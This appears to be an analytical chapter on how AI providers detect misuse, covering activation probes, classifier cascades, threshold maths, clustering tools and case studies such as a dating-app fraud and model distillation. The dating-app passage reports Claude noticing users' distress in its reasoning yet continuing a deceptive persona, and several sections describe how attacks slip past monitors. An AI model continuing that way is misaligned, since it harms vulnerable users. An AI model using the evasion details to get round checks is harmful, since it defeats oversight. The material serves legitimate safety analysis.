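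Google's cascade differs in that the probe's score alone determines the outcome when it is very low or very high, and only the cases in between go to a language model. By passing about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kramár and colleagues got fewer errors than with either check alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap. This saves more computing, but when a very low or very high score is wrong, the mistake can reach the user without a second check.

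OpenAI's first check includes a fast classifier that detects only whether a conversation is about biology or cybersecurity. If it is, a second model uses reasoning to determine what kind of risk, if any, the answer poses, and blocks the answer if the risk is high. A topic is easier to recognise than an intention, so the first check should miss fewer harmful conversations than one that tried to detect intent. But nearly everything a working biologist asks has to go through the second check.

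### Finding the harmful part of a long session

When a model works as an agent, one session can run to hundreds of steps, most of them innocent. A provider that wants to step in has to know where the harm begins. Reflection AI, which makes the Beam models, designed its Iris Cyber Probe to find that point. The probe, described by Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, is a small neural network with about 350,000 parameters that reads Beam's activations at every token. It keeps a running summary of the session, so its score for a command can reflect a request from many steps earlier.

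They trained it on 52,387 sessions, just over half of them from real deployments and the rest from outside vendors and automated attacks on AI models. A language model divided each session into chunks, such as a single request or action, and labelled each chunk harmful or harmless by working through a fixed series of policy questions. The training set contained over a million labelled chunks.

The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On a popular service, that would still affect a very large number of people. At that threshold, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test set. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model from Moonshot AI used as a text monitor, detected 72.7%.

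The probe and Kimi K3 were nearly equal at detecting whether a session contained any harm, catching 94.1% and 92.6% of harmful sessions. At this threshold, the probe would add little for a provider that only wants to pick out accounts for review, but a lot for one that wants to stop a single command and let the rest of the work continue. At a stricter threshold, which flagged at most 1% of harmless validation sessions, the probe's lead on whole sessions was much larger. It caught 80.2% of harmful sessions, and Kimi K3 caught 64.9%.

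The comparison also favours the probe in other ways. The same labelling process produced its training labels and the test labels, so the probe had already learned to match that process's judgements. Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per chunk. The researchers left out chunks for which the labelling model gave no settled answer, which removed many of the hard cases that a provider would most like help with. On single requests, as opposed to long sessions, the probe did worse than Kimi K3 at low false-positive rates.

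The probe raised alarms later than the headline figure suggests. In 963 of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, about a third, it raised no alarm until after the first harmful chunk had ended, or raised none at all. Some damage may already have happened by the time a late alarm came.

Alfano and colleagues report that the probe reduced Beam's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. But the probe had its own graphics processor, in addition to the four that ran Beam, so output per processor fell by about a fifth. When the probe shared one of the four, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word grew from 288 to 385 milliseconds. This delay is still short, but in practice a probe can slow a system, or add to the hardware it needs, much more than a count of arithmetic operations implies.

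### What to do after a hit

The most direct response is to stop the answer. This prevents the most harm if the classifier is right but annoys the user most if it is wrong. OpenAI reduces the annoyance by pausing the answer when its activation classifiers raise an alarm, while a second check examines the content. The answer resumes if the check finds nothing harmful, so a false alarm delays the answer only briefly.

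Anthropic often sends a flagged request to a weaker model instead. If its biology classifier fires on Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which Anthropic says can't give a malicious user as much help. Requests about offensive hacking techniques go to the older Opus 4.8. A student will probably still get a good answer, but a scientist who needed the stronger model will not. Users can turn off automatic switching. Anthropic says the conversation then pauses when a request is flagged, and they can edit the message or choose a weaker model themselves.

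False positives do less damage under this arrangement, so the provider can tolerate more of them. Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless security requests on Fable 5 as a "safety margin", which it can widen or narrow. The checks also cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a user may trigger one with text that somebody else wrote. In some fields, including biology, Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A biologist can therefore be charged for a legitimate request that the classifier blocked by mistake.

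A provider could also weaken the answer without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was doing this on Fable for some work on AI development, and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to learn what triggers the safeguard. But an honest researcher who gets a poor answer may rely on it or waste days looking for an error, and can't appeal an undisclosed decision. Critics objected, and Anthropic now lists such requests among those it openly sends to Opus 5. This seems better, because a hidden restriction is most likely to harm people who trust the answer.

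If the evidence is weak or the possible harm is small, the provider can let the answer through and log that it was flagged. This doesn't inconvenience the user and lets an investigator look for a pattern later, but it doesn't prevent the first harm and is of little use if the provider has promised to keep no records. Logging suits a request for the fake bank email alone. A request for the email together with a page that collects passwords would justify stopping the answer.

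Human review gives the best chance of a sensible judgement, but it is far too slow for a live conversation and far too expensive for every flagged exchange. If a service handled 100 million exchanges a day and flagged 0.05% of them, reviewers would receive 50,000 cases daily. OpenAI waits until an account reaches a defined level of risk, then usually has automated systems examine it more closely. Only some of these cases reach a human reviewer.

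### How results change on real traffic

A classifier's error rates depend on the traffic as well as on the classifier. Alfano and colleagues kept the Iris Cyber Probe's threshold fixed, at the setting meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, and measured it on several kinds of data:

| Source of sessions | Harmful sessions detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks | 97.8% | 2.5% |
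| Real deployments | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan, a security-testing company | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | None in the sample | 0.56% |

The Gray Swan figure for harmless sessions is very uncertain because the sample was small. Excluding it, the false alarm rate still varied more than tenfold. At the same threshold, a company whose customers mostly write ordinary software might barely notice the probe, while one that serves security testers could receive many complaints.

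Detection drops most when the provider keeps false alarms low. At the stricter 1% setting, the probe caught 92.1% of the harmful synthetic sessions but only 72.7% of those from real deployments. A provider that tested it only on synthetic attacks would expect to miss about one harmful session in thirteen but would miss more than one in four.

Such gaps have several causes. Test authors tend to write obvious attacks, whereas real abuse is often mixed with ordinary work. Real sessions can also be much longer than the training examples, as Google found. Attackers change their behaviour once a defence is in place, and tests on recorded attacks can't capture this. When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked on Beam, the probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacking program had never been run against the probe, and for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks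 at least one successful attack still went undetected.

The refusal rate can also fall when a system is moved to a provider's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. On Anthropic's traffic, the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. But a provider can't know in advance whether the rate will rise or fall.

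A provider can find a classifier's false positives with a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores real traffic without affecting users. Anthropic ran its new system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. Reviewers can then check what the classifier flags before it blocks any customer's answer. A provider should repeat this for each product and each new model, especially if it uses probes. It should also test separately for missed abuse, using new attacks.

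## Setting the threshold when abuse is rare

When abuse is rare, most of the sessions that even a good classifier flags will be innocent. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1 in 1,000 is abusive, and its classifier catches 93.1% of the abusive sessions and flags 5% of the rest. The classifier's two rates come from the Iris Cyber Probe at its looser setting, but the 1-in-1,000 base rate is invented.

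| | Abusive | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 931 | 49,950 | 50,881 |
| Not flagged | 69 | 949,050 | 949,119 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 931 / 50,881, or 1.8%. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need about four and a half hours to find one abusive session. The classifier is still useful because a flagged session is 18 times as likely to be abusive as an average one.

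Catching more abuse would hardly raise precision, which would still be only 2% with perfect recall. If the classifier instead flagged 0.5% of legitimate sessions, precision would rise to 16%. The base rate matters as much as the false positive rate. The original classifier would have a precision of 16% on a service where 1 session in 100 was abusive, and less than 0.2% where it was 1 in 10,000. A provider therefore can't assume that a classifier's precision on one product will hold on another.

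### Checking what a rate counts

Published error rates often measure different things. In the example, 93.1% is the probe's detection rate for harmful chunks, while 5% was a target false-positive rate for whole sessions. Alfano and colleagues measured rates of 94.1% and 5.44% on whole test sessions, which would give a precision of 1.7%, so mixing the two kinds of rate makes little difference here. The rates for the stricter setting, 80.2% and 0.98%, would give a precision of 7.6%.

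At the looser setting, the probe flagged 10.83% of harmless chunks, twice the rate at which it flagged harmless sessions. Nearly all these false alarms came from sessions that also contained harm. The probe flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in those sessions, but only 0.8% of the chunks in wholly harmless ones. When the researchers read some of the false alarms, many seemed harmful, so some of the labels were probably wrong.

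Errors also add up over a long session. Anthropic runs its classifiers on every request to its Fable models. If a check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, and its errors were independent, about 18% of harmless sessions with 20 requests would contain at least one false flag. Errors add up across sessions too. At a false-positive rate of 5% per session, an honest user with 100 sessions in a year would collect about five flags, so a rule that banned users after three flags would mostly punish people for using the product a lot.

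### Adding a second check

Suppose a second check examines the 50,881 flagged sessions and keeps 90% of the correct flags, about 838, and 1% of the false ones, about 500. Precision rises from 1.8% to 63%, but recall falls to 84% because the second check drops 93 abusive sessions that the first had caught.

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before any check, the odds that a session is abusive are 1 to 999. Each check multiplies them by the share of abusive sessions it flags divided by the share of legitimate sessions it flags:

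after the first check: (1 / 999) × (93.1 / 5) = 0.0186, or 1.8%

after the second check: 0.0186 × (90 / 1) = 1.68, or 63%

The 1% in the second line has to be the error rate on sessions that the first check has flagged. A provider that measures it on ordinary traffic will probably get too low a figure, because flagged sessions are unusually hard to classify. They include the hospital trainer's fake bank email, which looks like fraud when judged by its text alone. If the two checks tend to make the same mistakes, and the second also flags 20% of the sessions that the first flagged wrongly, 9,990 false flags remain and precision is only about 8%.

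So a second check should use different evidence where possible, such as the account's age or what the user did next. Pairing a probe with a text classifier helps for the same reason. A human reviewer who sees only the passage that triggered the flag may well repeat the classifier's mistake.

High precision is hard to reach even with two good checks. To get 95% precision in the example, the second check could let through only 44 of the 49,950 false flags, fewer than one in a thousand.

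### When to act on a probability

Suppose a session has a probability p of being abusive. If the provider acts and is wrong, the action causes a cost C, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C. If the provider does nothing and the session is abusive, the miss costs M, so the expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Acting is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + M)

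The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrong action, so the provider doesn't need to put a money value on either. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong action, the provider should act when the probability of abuse is above 1%.

Different actions need different thresholds because some harm an innocent user more than others. Wrongly logging a flag slightly reduces the user's privacy, and wrongly blocking an answer wastes a few minutes. A wrongful ban may take away a tool that someone needs for work, and a wrongful report may lead to a police visit. The table below uses invented values for these harms and assumes that the missed abuse is a fraud that does 200 units of harm.

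| Action | Cost if wrong (C) | Cost of a miss (M) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Block the answer | 10 | 200 | 4.8% |
| Ban the account | 500 | 200 | 71% |
| Report the user to the police | 10,000 | 200 | 98% |

If one check flags a session, the probability of abuse is only 1.8%, so the provider should log the session and take no other action. If both checks flag it, the probability is 63%, and the provider can block the answer but should look for more evidence before banning the user.

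A milder action can be justified on weaker evidence. For example, Anthropic switches to a weaker model, which it described at the launch of Fable 5 as a far better experience than a refusal. If the switch does 2 units of harm to an innocent user instead of 10, the threshold falls from 4.8% to 1%, and a single flag is enough.

The table holds M at 200 for simplicity, but M should include only the harm that the action would prevent. If the provider has already blocked the answer, a ban prevents only later attempts, and few of those if the fraudster has spare accounts. Reporting a credible plan to kill someone might prevent far more harm than reporting a fraud. With M at 100,000, the threshold for going to the police would be 9%, so the same threshold can't be used for every kind of report.

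Innocent users bear most of the harm from false positives, and victims bear most of the harm from misses. A provider that counted only its own lost subscriptions and bad press would underestimate both.

### Turning a score into a probability

The 1.8% is an average over all flags, and the rule applies to each session separately. Suppose the flags in the example break down like this:

| Score | Flagged sessions | Abusive | Probability of abuse |
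|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Middle | 9,881 | 381 | 3.9% |
| Lowest | 40,000 | 50 | 0.1% |

The provider should block the answers in the top group and log those in the middle group. The bottom group isn't worth logging, although it contains almost four-fifths of the flags. If the provider judged all the flags by their average, it would log everything and block nothing.

A classifier's score differs from the probability that a session is abusive, because classifiers usually learn from data with far more abuse than real traffic contains. Alfano and colleagues, for example, gave harmful and harmless chunks equal weight in training. After training on an equal mix, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds of abuse are 9 to 1 in that mix. Where 1 session in 1,000 is abusive, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability of 0.9%. The safest way to find the real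 probability is to review a sample of sessions at each score level and count how many are abusive.

### When a miss could be catastrophic

If M is large enough, the rule can justify blocking a whole subject. Suppose wrongly blocking a biology question does 10 units of harm and helping someone make a biological weapon does a million. The threshold is then about 1 in 100,000. A provider that believed more than 1 in 100,000 biology requests came from someone making such a weapon should block all biology requests, unless it had a classifier good enough to clear some of them.

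Anthropic reasoned similarly when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". It said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which reduced how often biology-related queries were switched to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic could now recognise more of the harmless questions, although the possible harm was no smaller than before.

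I find the rule much less helpful here than for fraud, though, because nobody can measure either number.

A provider that estimates M at a billion instead of a million gets a threshold of 1 in 100 million, which would justify almost any restriction. C is also easy to underestimate, since it should include the treatments biologists would have found sooner if they hadn't been blocked.

### How Google DeepMind weighed its errors

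Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for each of their Gemini probes to minimise a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 for missed attacks. They gave false alarms on innocent security questions a weight of 2, because they considered it acceptable to flag these occasionally. That weight affected only the final scoring of the probes, since the data for setting thresholds contained no such questions.

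The weights make the false-alarm rate count ten times as much as the miss rate, but legitimate sessions vastly outnumber abusive ones. In the illustrative traffic, one percentage point of false alarms is 9,990 sessions, while one percentage point of misses is 10. Per session, a miss therefore counts about 100 times as much as a false alarm, which means acting when the probability of abuse is above 1%. If only 1 session in 10,000 were abusive, the same weights would make a miss count 1,000 times as much. A provider that weights error rates therefore has to estimate the base rate to know how much weight it is giving each missed session.

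In an earlier version, the researchers gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. The change had a large effect on their preferred probe:

| Test | Weight of 1 | Weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless short coding requests flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attack requests missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
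| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten by another AI model missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

If each of the million sessions were one short request, the higher weight would catch about 81 more abusive sessions and add about 4,900 false alarms, or about 60 false alarms for each extra catch. The higher weight is worth using if missing an abusive session is more than 60 times as bad as a false alarm. The tradeoff is worse for security professionals, because their innocent questions trigger the probe more than three times as often as before.

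### Looking for abuse that the classifier missed

The classifier in the example leaves 69 abusive sessions among the 949,119 it doesn't flag. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions contains 0.7 abusive ones on average, and about half of such samples contain none.

Finding no abuse in a sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions is weak evidence that the provider missed none. If a share q of the unflagged sessions is abusive, the chance of such a sample is (1 − q)^10,000. This falls to 5% when q is about 3 in 10,000, or about 285 of the 949,119 unflagged sessions. The provider could therefore say with 95% confidence only that it had missed no more than about 285 abusive sessions, so its recall might be anywhere from 77% to 100%.

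A monitor that raises no false flags in a test may still raise many in deployment. GLM-5.3 Flash, one of the text monitors that Alfano and colleagues tested, flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. They calculate that its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.12%, which would mean 1,200 false flags in a million harmless sessions.

A sample large enough to include ten missed sessions on average would contain about 138,000 sessions. At five minutes each, reading them would take one person more than six years of full-time work. If reviewers wrongly judged 1 harmless session in 1,000 to be abusive, a sample of 10,000 would give them ten false discoveries and less than one real one on average. A second reviewer should therefore check every session the first reviewer judges abusive.

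Sampling where misses are likely is more efficient. Suppose 50 of the 69 misses are among the 50,000 unflagged sessions with the highest scores. A random sample of 10,000 from that group would contain ten of them on average. OpenAI has a tool for this kind of search, LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating. But a search guided by the classifier's scores won't find abuse that the classifier scores very low, so part of the sample should still be drawn at random from all unflagged sessions.

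Abuse discovered without the classifier provides a separate test of its recall. If victims and outside investigators report 40 abusive sessions and the classifier had flagged 30, its recall on those cases was 75%. That figure will overestimate its recall on all abuse if outsiders mostly notice crude abuse that is also easy for the classifier to detect.

### Published rates from live traffic

Several figures from 2025 and 2026 show how often Anthropic's safeguards intervene. The figure for Fable 5.1 comes from Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a software vendor's blog post that cites Anthropic.

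| Date | Safeguard | Published figure | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | First constitutional classifiers | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | Conversation |
| December 2025 | Probe and classifier on Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5% sent to the second check, 0.05% refused | Query |
| June 2026 | All classifiers on Fable 5 at launch | Triggered in under 5% | Session |
| September 2026 | Hacking safeguards on Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions | Claude Code session |

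The launch figure for Fable 5 is about a hundred times the December one, but the two are hardly comparable because Fable's classifiers covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model, and because a session can contain many queries. The September figure comes without a starting rate, so readers can't tell from it how many sessions the safeguards still interrupt. Rates also move both up and down. In June, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

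Like the 0.05%, the other figures count correct and mistaken interventions together, so none of them is a false-positive rate, but each sets a rough upper limit on it. If Fable's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, they can't have wrongly interrupted much more than 5% of legitimate sessions. Since they blocked most biology questions on purpose, their false-positive rate was probably not far below their trigger rate. For the December system, the 0.05% could be mostly real attempts to get weapons information or mostly questions from chemistry students. Anthropic would have to publish how many of the refused queries its reviewers judged abusive for readers to know which.

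It would also have to define what counts as a mistake. Anthropic calls it a false positive when a classifier flags content outside its intended scope. Dual-use virology is within that scope, so blocking a vaccine researcher's legitimate work in that field would not count as a false positive.

A test on a few hundred prompts can't show that a classifier's false-positive rate is low enough for use where abuse is rare. Anthropic reported that its classifier for nuclear weapons questions detected 94.8% of them with no false positives, in a test on hundreds of synthetic prompts. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If the test had 100 harmless prompts, zero false positives could still be compatible with a false-positive rate of 3%, or 30,000 false flags in a million harmless sessions.

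Base rates are even scarcer. The closest thing to one comes from an accident described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything these people had typed for harmful biological content.

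The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and people whose job was to attack the model had produced another 378. Staff read the remaining 62 and found a few possibly dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

If Sonnet 5 missed nothing, finding no misuse in 133 million exchanges would put the rate below about 1 in 44 million. But that limit depends on the recall of a single AI search, and staff read only 30 of the transcripts attributed to deliberate testing. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job as a tester at one of its vendors. Most of the conversations were also short, and the contractors were paid to do assigned tasks, while members of the public choose their own. The figure therefore can't be used as the base rate for a public chatbot, even for biological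 weapons, and it doesn't cover fraud or hacking.

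## Finding abuse in patterns of use

A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site for its owner or running a click farm, which fakes clicks to cheat advertisers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain what Anthropic's classifiers could miss. Each click is harmless, so a classifier is right to give it a low score, and a lower threshold wouldn't help. The two uses differ in how many clicks there are and where they go, which a provider can learn only by studying many sessions together.

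### Grouping similar sessions

Usage analytics usually starts with summaries. For the five hypothetical accounts that ask for forty fake bank emails in nine languages, a language model reads each session and writes a short description, such as "wants an email in which a bank urges customers to log in". Other programs record simple facts, such as the language and the number of messages.

The next program turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can then sort the descriptions into groups, or clusters, with a method called k-means. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program picks k starting points as centres. It assigns each description to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its descriptions, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. The aim is to make this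 total small:

total = sum over all descriptions of (distance to the centre of its cluster)²

If k, the number of clusters, is too small, the forty emails disappear into a huge cluster of business letters. If it is too large, they may be split among several clusters that each look trivial. Once the clusters are formed, a model reads samples from each one and gives it a title, so that an analyst can scan thousands of clusters without opening the sessions.

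The program compares meanings, so it can group the forty emails even if no two share a sentence. It will also include the hospital trainer's email, which means the same thing. An analyst can use a cluster to decide where to look, but can't tell from it who is a fraudster.

### Linking accounts

The provider then has to find out whether the same people are behind several accounts. It compares traits such as payment details, network addresses and sign-up times. A match is weaker evidence when many innocent people share the trait.

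Suppose a fraudster at a university runs five accounts, and the provider has banned one of them. Another 8,000 accounts use the same network address because the whole campus shares a connection.

| Traits shared with the banned account | Fraudster's other accounts | Other people's accounts | Chance that a match is the fraudster's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | 4 | 8,000 | 0.05% |
| Network address and hour of sign-up | 4 | 12 | 25% |
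| Network address, hour of sign-up and payment card | 4 | 1 | 80% |

If a lecturer had told 200 students to open accounts during the same class, the second row of these invented figures would contain at least 200 innocent accounts, and the chance would fall to 2% or less. The students might also send nearly identical requests that evening, because they all have the same homework.

Accounts from a single office can match on every trait. If a company buys 300 licences on one morning with one card, all 300 accounts share an address, a sign-up time and a payment method. The match correctly shows that one organisation controls the accounts, which is allowed.

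Correctly linking an account to an abuser doesn't show that the account was used for abuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a small Russian team that used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, but eight of them were used only for ordinary freelance work. Banning all nine is defensible, since the team could have moved the drone work to any of them. But the provider should record only one as used for weapons development.

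Volume and timing provide further clues. Accounts that stop sending requests at the same minute are probably run by the same program, and a sudden jump in one customer's traffic may mean someone has stolen its access key. But a shop that rewrites 50,000 product descriptions overnight causes the same kind of jump. It therefore helps to compare an account with its own history and with similar businesses, instead of applying one limit to everyone.

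### Handing a case to an investigator

An investigator can't read thousands of sessions, so Anthropic developed a second layer of summaries. Sumers and colleagues first had a model summarize each exchange, which could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries then fit into a single request, and the model used them to write a report on everything one user had done. The report assigned the activity to a tier of harm and cited the exchanges that supported its conclusion.

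The reviewer read the report first. If it seemed to show a breach, the reviewer opened the cited exchanges and a random sample of the user's other exchanges. The random sample matters because the model that reached the conclusion also chose the citations, and might have picked the only three alarming exchanges out of a thousand.

Anthropic's staff compared the short summaries with the originals and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the activity was harmful. If the same 4% inaccuracy rate held for a report built on 300 summaries, about 12 would be misleading. That is tolerable if a person checks the originals, but not if the report leads straight to a ban.

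The method also found harm that nobody had listed. The model had instructions to report known kinds of abuse and anything else that was plainly harmful, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. Excluding known testers, though, the worst behaviour that Sumers and colleagues found in real use was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

After the hand-over, Anthropic's investigators work out what the user was doing and how and, if the evidence allows, try to identify who is responsible. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the company's defences.

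### Clio and what came after it

Anthropic first described the grouping method in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024), which presented a tool that let staff study a million conversations without reading them. Much of the work was unrelated to abuse, such as the finding that more than a tenth of conversations were about building web and mobile apps. One run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

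To protect privacy, Clio's models left personal details out of the summaries and deleted any cluster description that still contained some. Clio also discarded clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. Under that rule, Clio would discard the forty fake bank emails.

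When Anthropic used Clio to look for abuse, it switched off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. The results could also be traced to individual accounts, although only a few authorised staff could see them. The term "privacy-preserving" in the paper's title therefore applies mainly to the research version. The safety version protects users by restricting access, which is a weaker guarantee but probably unavoidable if the aim is to ban someone.

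It found several networks of accounts. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were automated and working together, and Anthropic removed them. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. Anthropic says it generally doesn't remove accounts for a single breach of its rule on sexual content, but that it banned these because they were coordinated.

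Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, some classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, harmless networking code and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Checking whole clusters takes much less work than sampling unflagged sessions at random, but the researchers treated Claude's ratings as the truth, so they couldn't find abuse that both Claude and the classifiers missed.

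Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations, and it recovered the right topic category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. This test measured how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, not how well it finds abuse. A single catastrophic request doesn't form a cluster, and the researchers warn that Clio can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent. They did not automatically ban users for appearing in a cluster, since some of those users might have done nothing wrong.

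By March 2025, Anthropic's investigators were using Clio and the two-layer summaries alongside classifiers, according to the company's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). The two systems announced in 2026, Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, extend pattern analysis to customers with zero data retention. OpenAI had previously checked those customers' exchanges only one at a time.

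An OpenAI manager gave Axios an example of what Private Safety Processing might catch. In one conversation, a user asks about a weakness in a company's software. In a later one, the same user asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A network administrator could easily ask both questions in the same week, so this pattern is only a reason to look further.

### A dating app or a companion app

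In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that an app studio based in China had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person.

A reviewer who read one exchange would have seen a character flirting with someone. The operator's standing instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Claude sometimes recognised the harm in its reasoning but carried on as the persona.

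The fraud became clear only from the rest of the business. Users paid for additional messages and matches. The studio's software invented likes and visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. The studio also hired real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make live video calls and follow users on social media so the personas would seem real. Its developers' documents described a part of the apps that was active only during app store review.

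A legitimate companion app can have thousands of personas, keep them in character and charge for messages. Its customers know that they are talking to a machine, but they may have learned this from a sign-up screen that the provider never sees. The simplest way to tell such an app from one that deceives people about this is to look at how the app is advertised.

The studio's instructions could have prompted that check much sooner. They told the personas never to reveal that they were automated, although Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI. That instruction alone doesn't prove fraud, because a companion service may use similar wording to keep a story going after telling its customers that they are talking to an AI. But a provider that finds such an instruction behind two million messages should have someone download the app.

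### Sanctions evasion or a purchasing department

The second case involved one user, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, who was buying goods with both civilian and military uses. The goods included German-made magnetometers (which measure magnetic fields), several thousand solar wafers for use in space, and oxygen systems for aircrew. Anthropic concluded that the customers were probably in the Russian government and defence industry, but it could not confirm this for every order.

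Most requests were for work that purchasing departments do every day. The manager asked Claude to find suppliers, write requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian, compare prices and fill in tender documents. Purchasing departments also buy through distributors in Hong Kong when a manufacturer has no local office, and an agent may hide the final customer's name so that the supplier can't sell to the customer directly.

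When Anthropic compared the documents, it found conflicting accounts of the orders. The emails to suppliers described the buyer as an unnamed research organisation, and the manager claimed the magnetometers were for biomedical work. For some orders, however, the same user cited contracts with Russian government or defence customers. Claude also helped plan routes through other countries to hide the goods' destination. In briefings to a director, the manager acknowledged that European rules blocked direct supply and described a third country as a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction".

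The briefings show that one message can sometimes reveal nearly everything, if the provider can find it among hundreds of price lists. Grouping users by topic would not help much, because this user would be grouped with thousands of honest buyers. A report on everything the account had done would be far more useful, especially if it compared what the user told different people about the same order.

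People who run a scheme together have to explain it to each other, so their paperwork is often more revealing than what they send to outsiders. OpenAI found the same in the Cambodian network that ran a fake dating agency. The network's chat messages could pass for clumsy flirting, but the scammers also asked ChatGPT for daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, their estimate of how much money they could take by the end of the scam.

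### Copying a model or testing it

Distillation can be legitimate. A developer may train a small model on a larger one's answers, with permission, because this is cheaper than training it from scratch. Anthropic calls large, covert campaigns to copy a model without authorisation "illicit distillation". It attributes the largest such campaign it has measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models.

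A single exchange contained a programming or reasoning task and an instruction to write out the reasoning before the answer. Teachers, students and model testers regularly make such requests. A company comparing AI models may send each one 100,000 tasks in a fixed format, and it will often ask for the reasoning to see where a model went wrong.

Across the whole campaign, Anthropic saw the same fixed prompt in each request. At its peak, the traffic reached nearly 3 million exchanges in a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is up to about 860 exchanges per account on that day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. But Anthropic's figures for other Chinese companies show that a limit on each account's volume would have missed some campaigns completely:

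| Company | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day, at the peak | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | Under 6 |

An account that sends six requests a day looks like it belongs to an ordinary working person. In Moonshot's case, many of the requests did come from ordinary people, because Moonshot was secretly forwarding its own customers' questions to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. Neither the text nor the number of requests from one such account would reveal the campaign, so the provider has to find the link between accounts.

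Anthropic looks for irregularities in account data that point to reselling networks, then tries to identify the organisation behind them before acting. It says this works better than banning accounts one at a time. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 accounts in the first, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so sharing a reseller, like sharing a campus network, doesn't prove that two users belong to the same operation.

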